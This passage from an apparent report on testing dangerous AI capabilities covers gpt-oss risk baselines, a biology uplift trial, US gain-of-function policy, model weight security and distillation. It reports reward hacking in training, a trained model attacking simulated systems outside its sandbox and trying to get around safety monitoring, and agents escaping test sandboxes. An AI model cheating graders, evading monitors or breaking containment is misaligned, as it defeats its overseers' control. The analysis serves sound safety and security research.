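Estimating marginal risk requires a baseline, which is the best help an attacker could get without the capability. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used two baselines: a group of open-weight models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used o3's helpful-only version to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

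They then trained gpt-oss to do as well as it could in each field. In biology, it practised on questions from public and private datasets while using a web browser. In cybersecurity, it practised on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind set in student competitions. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test, and blocked websites that contained solutions so the model could not look them up.

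The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. On a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work, even gpt-oss without the extra training clearly outscored the other open-weight models.

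The cybersecurity results were less worrying. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but one attacking a live system would probably be noticed.

The researchers gave the special training only to gpt-oss. Other models might have done better with the same training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes it more cautious. But some of the scores are uncertain by several percentage points, and a model can be more dangerous than others in ways the scores do not measure, for instance by being easier to fine-tune. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already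 available to the public but would not significantly advance it.

OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 to run more safety tests, then went ahead. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions with refusals removed have since appeared. They criticise OpenAI for judging the release by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against a standard that keeps changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

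A baseline that rises with each release is a serious problem. If every developer may release a model that scores 3 points higher than the best public one, ten such releases raise the public frontier by 30 points, although each adds little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 helped to assess absolute risk, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry. If the researchers had used that as their baseline, gpt-oss could have scored below it and still been dangerous.

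A developer can use the same reasoning for a model that it plans to keep private. OpenAI's refusal-free copy of gpt-oss adds very little risk now that gpt-oss is public, because a thief could make one. The copy with extra biology training adds more, since a thief would need data, skill and money to reproduce it. A helpful-only version of a leading closed model adds the most, because a thief could not get it anywhere else.

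### From test scores to real harm

A test score measures what a model can write, which may be quite different from what it can help a person do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that studied this difference. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received safety training but no technical instruction, and spent eight weeks in a laboratory working on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence.

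The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish, but so few people finished that it couldn't rule out a substantial benefit. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

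Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Combining the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

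These models helped less than their high scores on written biology tests suggested, partly because they often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell. Written tests also tend to use experts' questions and vocabulary, whereas the participants had to work out what to ask. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

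Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An expert might have got more out of the same models, and newer models or better tools might have helped the novices more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. For these reasons, a developer could not use it to show that a model is safe. But the trial does show that a high score does not establish that a novice could carry out the work. A team estimating marginal risk should say whom it expects the model to help, and with what.

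### Training a model for the dangerous task

Scores can be too low as well as too high. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that developers usually fail to test the versions that matter most. A general-purpose model may do moderately well at a dangerous task such as designing a new biological weapon, while a version trained for that task could do much better. If nobody builds and tests the specialised version, the developer will underestimate what an attacker could achieve.

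Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to testing of this kind, and he saw little evidence that the company was doing it. In its gpt-oss work, published later that year, OpenAI did much of what he asked for, at least for one model. A reader who helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 replied that he had warned colleagues then that the tests would be worse than useless without fine-tuning. Presumably he meant that a low score would reassure people when it shouldn't.

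The obvious objection is that the test creates the danger it is meant to guard against. To learn how good a model could become at designing weapons, a developer has to train it to design weapons, and then has to protect both the weights and the training data. If the original model is closed and well guarded, no outsider could have done that training, so the danger would not exist without the test.

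This objection is much weaker for an open-weight model, which attackers can specialise as soon as it is public. Adler's case is also fairly strong where a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers. For other closed models, the developer has to weigh what it would learn against the risk of theft, and it could begin by testing any specialised versions it already has. Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better tools around it. Adler agreed but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

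### Safer substitutes

Before training a dangerous model, a team can look for something less dangerous, such as a smaller model, that would answer the same question. A smaller model is less useful to a thief and less able to cause trouble if it gets out of a test. But it may also be too weak to show the ability or behaviour the team wants to study. OpenAI made gpt-oss in two sizes, and Wallace and colleagues tested the larger because it was more capable. If they had tested only the smaller one, they would have learned little from a low score about the worst an attacker could do.

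A harmless proxy task has some of the same difficulties as the real task without being dangerous. Hong and colleagues had participants produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. It carried a gene for a fluorescent protein, so anyone who succeeded would have made cells glow green. Most of OpenAI's biology tests also used harmless questions, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure. The released gpt-oss refused substantially on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, so a developer could get useful results from the other three without removing refusals. The disadvantage is that researchers have to argue that success at the proxy predicts success at the real task.

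Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data. A team studying why models cheat doesn't need a model that knows virology. The removal has to be thorough, since OpenAI's halving of some biology datasets had no clear effect on gpt-oss, as described earlier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the data can make a model resist later tampering. But retraining a large model from scratch is much more expensive than altering an existing one.

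The last substitute is to simulate the tools. A model acts on a computer by writing commands and reading the replies. If a second model writes those replies, the first can try to break into a server that doesn't exist. Anthropic used this method in the August 2026 experiment described earlier, in which it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating.

Anthropic ran the experiment to learn what a model would be like if nobody had filtered the flaws out of its training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with an automatic way of scoring success. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training of a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of this. In April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month, and flagged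 more than 10% of those in use for faults of various kinds. It suspected that the remaining flaws had contributed to the break-ins during testing that it disclosed in July.

All 80 environments came from Anthropic's real training work. In some, a model had cheated during a training run, and in the others reviewers had found that cheating was possible. After training, the researchers put the model in simulated situations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another model simulating every tool. The trained model attacked simulated systems outside its sandbox, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

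The most informative result is that the same model had not gone as far before the training. Both versions were tested in the same simulator, so an unrealistic simulator probably does not explain the whole difference between them. It is harder to infer how either would behave on the real internet, because a model may act differently if it realises that nothing around it is real. Anthropic's preliminary view of its own July incidents is that models told they were in a simulation may have explained away signs that they were not. If so, believing it is in a simulation can make a model more likely to act recklessly, and a simulated test could exaggerate the danger.

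Simulated tools also contain only the actions a model takes through them, not the information it writes. Advice about biological weapons is as hazardous in a simulation's transcript as anywhere else. A model trained without that knowledge could have cheated in the same way, with less hazardous information to reveal. Teams may therefore need to combine substitutes and check which risks each one leaves uncontained.

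### Conditions, a stopping point and outside approval

If no substitute will do, the team needs written conditions for the work, including where the weights stay and who may use them. It should also decide in advance when to stop. The MegaSyn researchers could have stopped at the first known nerve agent, but a run that takes less than six hours leaves little time to make that decision partway through. In fine-tuning, OpenAI's High threshold could serve as a stopping point. If a model crosses it, the developer knows that it can't release the weights, and training the model further to see how dangerous it could get would add danger without changing that decision. The repeated extensions for the smallpox stocks suggest that stopping points also matter for keeping a capability.

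People who have spent months on a project are badly placed to judge whether it should continue, so the last step is to get outside approval. An ethics board approved the trial by Hong and colleagues. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on this advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Even a careful review may therefore be only partly independent.

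Outside review is less developed at the AI companies. SecureBio helped test gpt-oss, but OpenAI made the decision. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio also reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and calls this the first review of its kind. Seeing the full evidence lets a reviewer find errors that the public can't, but it doesn't give the reviewer the power to stop the work before it begins.

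US rules for biology now come closer to that. On 20 July 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved a policy to replace the 2024 rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. The White House had promised new restrictions in May 2025, but Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without any. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the federal health agency for emergency preparedness, the policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories before work can go ahead.

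According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), research falls under the ban if it aims at, reaches, or has a substantial risk of reaching one of several listed outcomes, and if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more transmissible and making immunisation less effective. Earlier US rules relied mainly on lists of germs, while this policy can apply to any agent, much as Pannu and colleagues recommend for AI. Institutions must also check all of their life-science projects.

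Borderline projects go to an independent, government-wide review body. Under the policy ASPR (2026) published, this body must make sure that a project does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Applicants must supply an analysis of risks and benefits, but a project can't receive federal money if the reviewers find that it meets the definition. The policy still allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures.

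An AI company could adopt several of these rules, such as screening every project by its possible outcome and letting outsiders decide on borderline ones, but the policy would seldom require it to. The policy works through federal funding, and Congress would have to legislate to stop such research at every US organisation, according to a passage of the policy quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2026). The policy also mostly doesn't cover work done only on a computer. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) explains that computational research is banned if it results in a dangerous biological agent, but is otherwise acceptable unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The only AI measure reported in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) is a plan for a group of agencies to monitor developments.

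Parts of the system are still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Federal agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance, or until mid-November if they count from the policy's date. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), in its *Request for Comment* (2026), invited views on a companion policy about laboratory safety until 19 October. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. AI developers who borrow the outcome-based approach would have the same difficulty, because a rule for models that "could help cause severe harm" would cover almost any capable model unless it also specified how much help, and to whom.

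### Is this gain-of-function research?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In the best-known cases, which became public in 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka produced forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics thought the knowledge was not worth the risk of an escape. Wain-Hobson, who supports the new US policy, reads it as prohibiting experiments like these.

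Biologists still disagree about whether such work protects anyone. Reason quoted NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that it "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear restricting carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

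Training a model to be dangerous looks similar to gain-of-function research. In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, Roberts was struck that governments regulate that research heavily, while as of 2024 he had seen only encouragement for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Much red teaming creates nothing more dangerous than what was there before. The comparison fits deliberate training better, because researchers make a hazard in order to learn about it, and if it escapes, it can harm people who never agreed to the experiment. The July 2026 break-ins showed that an AI system can get out of a test without anyone stealing it.

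The best argument for creating a dangerous capability is that nobody can test a detector without something to detect. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online discussion, asks how researchers could check a method for spotting a model that is acquiring dangerous abilities if they never built any of those abilities themselves. Without such experiments, their protections would have to work the first time they were needed. AI researchers can also argue, as virologists usually can't, that the capability they fear already exists or soon will. A virus may never evolve in nature the way it did in a laboratory, whereas Özcan and colleagues counted thousands of models on Hugging Face whose refusals people had deliberately removed.

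How far this argument applies depends on what the researchers build. Removing a model's refusals mostly reveals abilities it already has, so "gain of function" describes it poorly, although the resulting model still needs guarding. A model organism does gain a trait, but in Anthropic's experiment the trait came from flaws that had occurred in real training, and the company had good reason to study their effects. Training a closed model to excel at weapons design is the closest parallel to the bird flu experiments, because it would add an ability that attackers may have no other way to get. It therefore makes most sense in this case to adopt the biologists' strictest practice and require outside reviewers to agree before the training starts.

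## Protecting the weights from theft

Once a team has approved and trained a dangerous model, it has to give some people and computers access to the weights and keep everyone else out. Less dangerous models have already leaked. In 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA with selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said a customer's employee had leaked it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites both cases and introduced much of the vocabulary that developers now use to discuss weight security.

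RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. A strong defence against one does not make up for a weak defence against another, because a thief can choose which to use. It therefore helps to ask which thieves each measure would stop.

### What each measure stops

A programme needs an inventory of every copy of its weights, because it can't guard copies it doesn't know about. Copies of a single model may be on the machines that trained it, the machines researchers use for further training, the servers that answer staff and customers, and the systems of outside organisations that run the model themselves. RAND counts stray copies with weaker protection among its 38 routes to theft, since they let a thief avoid the main defences. Without an inventory, even a fairly ordinary hacker may find an unguarded copy. According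 to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

The programme should also reduce standing access, which is permission that stays on instead of being granted for a particular task. Each person or program with standing access gives an outsider another account to steal. The attack on LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Limiting how many people can reach the weights leaves attackers fewer such computers to exploit.

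Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. One compromise is to let researchers use the model through an interface that returns answers but can't return the weights. This suits evaluators, who mostly need to question the model, but it is less suitable for the many defensive researchers who retrain models or study their internal workings.

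Encryption at rest scrambles the stored weights, so someone who steals a disk or finds an old backup can't read them without the key. It doesn't protect a model while it is running, because the chips need the unencrypted weights. Confidential computing protects weights in use by decrypting them only inside a part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. It is meant to stop a hacker who has taken over the server, or an employee of the cloud company that owns it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. A very capable attacker may still be able to work out secrets from a chip's timing or electrical emissions.

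Requiring two people to approve access to the weights stops a single dishonest employee, or an outsider with one stolen account, from taking them. Two people working together could still do so, as could an attacker who finds a flaw in the software that enforces the rule. The rule also depends on the second person paying attention, which becomes less likely if the same colleague has to approve dozens of requests a day. It doesn't prevent misuse by people who are allowed to use the model, since they don't need to take the weights.

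### Slowing the file on its way out

Limits on egress (data leaving a computer system or network) help when the other measures have failed, because a thief who has reached the weights over a network still has to send them somewhere. The one-terabyte model in the earlier example, which has a trillion parameters (learned numbers), is eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time the thief needs.

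| What the thief sends | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at one byte each (1 terabyte) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same model at half a byte each (500 gigabytes) | 7 minutes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 100 billion parameters at half a byte each (50 gigabytes) | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A small add-on to a public model (1 gigabyte) | 1 second | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |

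The top row shows why egress limits are attractive. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the whole model before anyone had investigated the alarm, whereas a limit of one megabit a second would give security staff three months to notice and cut the connection.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing the weights. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who controlled much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights out before being detected. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

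Compression makes limits on outgoing data less effective. Engineers routinely store each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality, and a thief could do the same before sending the file. The thief may also accept a greater loss of quality than a paying customer would. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a compressed copy.

The protection drops much further for smaller models. At one megabit a second, a thief would need only about a week to copy out the biology-trained version of gpt-oss that OpenAI withheld, even if it filled its 80-gigabyte chip. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store everything the model learns during fine-tuning in a small add-on. If the original model is public, a thief needs only the add-on and could copy it within hours. Smaller models are easier to steal, though they may be safer substitutes for large ones in other ways.

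A thief can also leak the file slowly enough to avoid attention. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, so a theft that takes 93 days is quite feasible. The thief could send pieces from many machines at once, or hide them in traffic the company expects.

The company can't set its limit on total outgoing data below what legitimate work needs without cutting off customers. Suppose a service is holding 10,000 conversations at once, and the model writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second in each, at four bytes per token. The answers alone come to 32 megabits a second, and at that rate a thief could send out a terabyte in under three days. The company therefore also has to check where the data is going and whether the answers are really the model's.

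RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their value probably depends on the system. If a helpful-only model serves 20 evaluators instead of 10,000 customers, the same assumptions give 0.064 megabits a second. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take about four years. Output limits could therefore work much better for a large research model with few users than for a commercial product, provided the evaluators need only text.

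A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a portable drive. For its higher security levels, RAND also recommends banning personal devices near the machines that hold the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should be able to resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

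| Level | Whose attacks it should mostly stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Commercial security tools, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of sensitive actions, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
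| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state is willing to spend on one target. For SL4, RAND had in mind operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and for SL5, only the few it cares about most. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

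The levels are less precise than they look. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND also describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a complete standard or a set of rules for compliance. A developer's claim to be at SL3 is therefore its own judgement, unless it says who tested the system and how.

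Later work has tried to make the top level achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first named author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of requirements for AI data centres, while considering how to keep them productive. These proposals help developers plan new buildings, but they are not evidence that any existing building is secure.

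A thief may also want to know how a model was made. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques that improve AI systems, and lists 44 ways to steal them. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee could pass one on in a short conversation, which egress limits on the servers would not prevent. This matters for defensive research because a good recipe for making a public model dangerous could be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

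### What developers claim, and who has checked

Anthropic's best-known commitment is its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which it put into effect in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of rules that tied protections to a model's abilities. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covered attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with similar resources. The standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3.

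Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable for a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help novices make known weapons. But a state that steals such a model may lose it in turn, as the NSA lost EternalBlue, and novices could then obtain it. The argument is also much weaker for a model that is good at hacking, because skilled attackers may gain the most from it. Anthropic has since described Mythos as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers.

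The standard also has a large exception for insiders. On 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic revised the policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders". It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so many ordinary researchers and engineers might qualify. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to take the weights, presumably including many who work on helpful-only models.

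Anthropic reported having more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, which it had said in 2023 it was introducing. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5–10% that its standard called for. Outside auditors examined the company for several general security certificates, and earlier audits of its ASL-3 plans led to what Anthropic called important suggestions. These audits are decent evidence that Anthropic has a functioning security programme, but weaker evidence that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal the weights. Anthropic also said it still needed to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, any one of which could be enough for a thief.

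In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen these defences, after concluding that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protections. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so that data can leave only by approved routes. This is stronger than limiting transfer speed alone, though a thief may still be able to hide data in an approved route. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

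Anthropic does not claim that its protections are enough to stop a determined state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that ASL-3 still does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel methods of attack. Anthropic says that no leading developer can reliably stop such states. The company lists ten main controls over the weights but has redacted caveats on six, without saying which. Readers therefore can't tell whether the hidden caveats are minor or would let a thief get past the control, though there are good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses.

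Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and attackers are getting help from AI faster than defenders can improve. It also thinks blocking misuse of a model through ordinary accounts will make its weights more tempting to steal.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, says the company aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, including some to the physical security of its data centres. Anthropic has also built prototypes of its main research systems on isolated networks to see how much they would slow its work. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. The prototypes did not include matching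 physical security, so they are better evidence of how much isolation would slow research than of how well it would prevent theft.

A second prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect tampering with the model's output. It might also help against the slow leaks described above, since a thief who hides pieces of the weights in a model's answers has to change those answers. Anthropic says the project has already caught one harmless fault.

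The policy that contains these plans has changed considerably since 2025. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the section's reference to RAND's SL4 and its call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. However, these recommendations do not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 unilaterally.

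OpenAI also ties security to a model's abilities. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a model rated High must have a specified set of security controls. OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for the next rating, Critical, and said it would halt development of any such model until it had one. In August 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and that it had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September and began a limited release. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI enforced the controls, but outsiders cannot tell from it which thieves the controls would stop.

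Outside reviewers have paid more attention to what models can do than to how well companies guard them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and SecureBio reviewed the section on chemical and biological risks. Neither section is about weight security, which the report covers in an appendix. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk said that developers' actual security levels are not publicly stated anywhere, and could give only a personal estimate. Most of what the public knows about weight security therefore comes from the companies.

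### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

The most detailed public challenge to these claims concerns the companies that own the computers. In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its own policy. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, so the weights must be there. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights, the team could get physical access to the machines and alter the records of who had been there. Habryka thought a competent team with such access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

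Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant the cloud companies could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

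Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft. At the current level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought this threat required security against most opportunistic attackers.

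Much of the argument was about the word "insider". Habryka thought its natural meaning was Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that extending it to people with access at the cloud companies would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom were at Anthropic. He did not know why the policy used a broader phrase, access to "systems that process model weights", and said he would push for clearer wording. He later said he believed Anthropic was well protected against partners' employees who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted those partners.

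Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would judge an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that the executives would be risking prison and their company's future. Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain.

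Habryka's reading of "insider" seems more natural, since the standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers. But an unclear policy does not show that the weights were easy to steal. That depends on how well the machines protect weights in use, and neither side published evidence on this. An Anthropic paper recommends such protections, and Habryka inferred from it that the company's data centres did not yet have all of them. This inference is plausible but indirect.

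The cloud problem is easier to avoid for a model that has no customers. A company that sells access to a model around the world needs copies in many data centres, but a helpful-only model built for a few evaluators can stay on a few machines that its developer controls. This option is not always available, because a restricted model may share its weights with a public one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, so a thief who stole the public product's weights would also have the restricted model.

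### Losing a capability without losing the file

In distillation, someone sends a model many requests, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Developers do this legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but an outsider can also do it to a competitor's model without access to the weights. The copy is partial because the second model learns mainly from the kinds of answers its owner collected. The owner also needs a reasonably good model to start with.

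Egress limits offer little protection against distillation, since the attacker collects answers that the developer means to send. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk areas such as coding, hacking and biology. If each transcript contained 20,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts would take up 0.8 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the trillion-parameter model.

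Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It presents distillation by foreign laboratories as a threat to national security and to American export controls. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its products, so its warnings deserve some caution. But the risk is real if a copied model can do dangerous work and nobody has trained it to refuse. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes notable cases from the previous nine months (Anthropic, 2026). Only one involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and it was illicit distillation.

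One defence is to make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases many of the remarks the main model makes between its actions, because these reveal how it approaches a task. To test the defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced the benefit of that training in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are not yet very robust against deliberate attempts to get around them.

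Developers can also limit who gets answers from a model, but this too can fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors exploited a flaw to get a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The contractors never reached the weights, but someone with such a key could collect a model's answers for distillation.

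A public model's safeguards should keep some of the most dangerous answers from anyone trying to copy its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A helpful-only model gives those answers, so its transcripts would be much better training material for copying dangerous abilities. Evaluators often save thousands of these transcripts in files that are far smaller than the weights and easier to share by accident. A research programme should therefore include transcripts in its inventory and restrict access to them almost as tightly as access to the model.

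## Containing a model while it is tested without safeguards

When evaluators test a dangerous model without its safeguards, they have to protect its weights from outsiders and also keep the model from affecting anyone outside the test. In a typical cybersecurity test, they tell a model to break into a practice computer, give it tools, and let it work for hours without approving each step. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent, and each attempt at a task a run. If the sandbox has a way out, the agent may attack real computers.

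In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents had done this during their tests. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. What follows comes mainly from the three organisations' own accounts, and although they have the best evidence of what happened, they also have reputations to protect.

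### The warnings OpenAI missed

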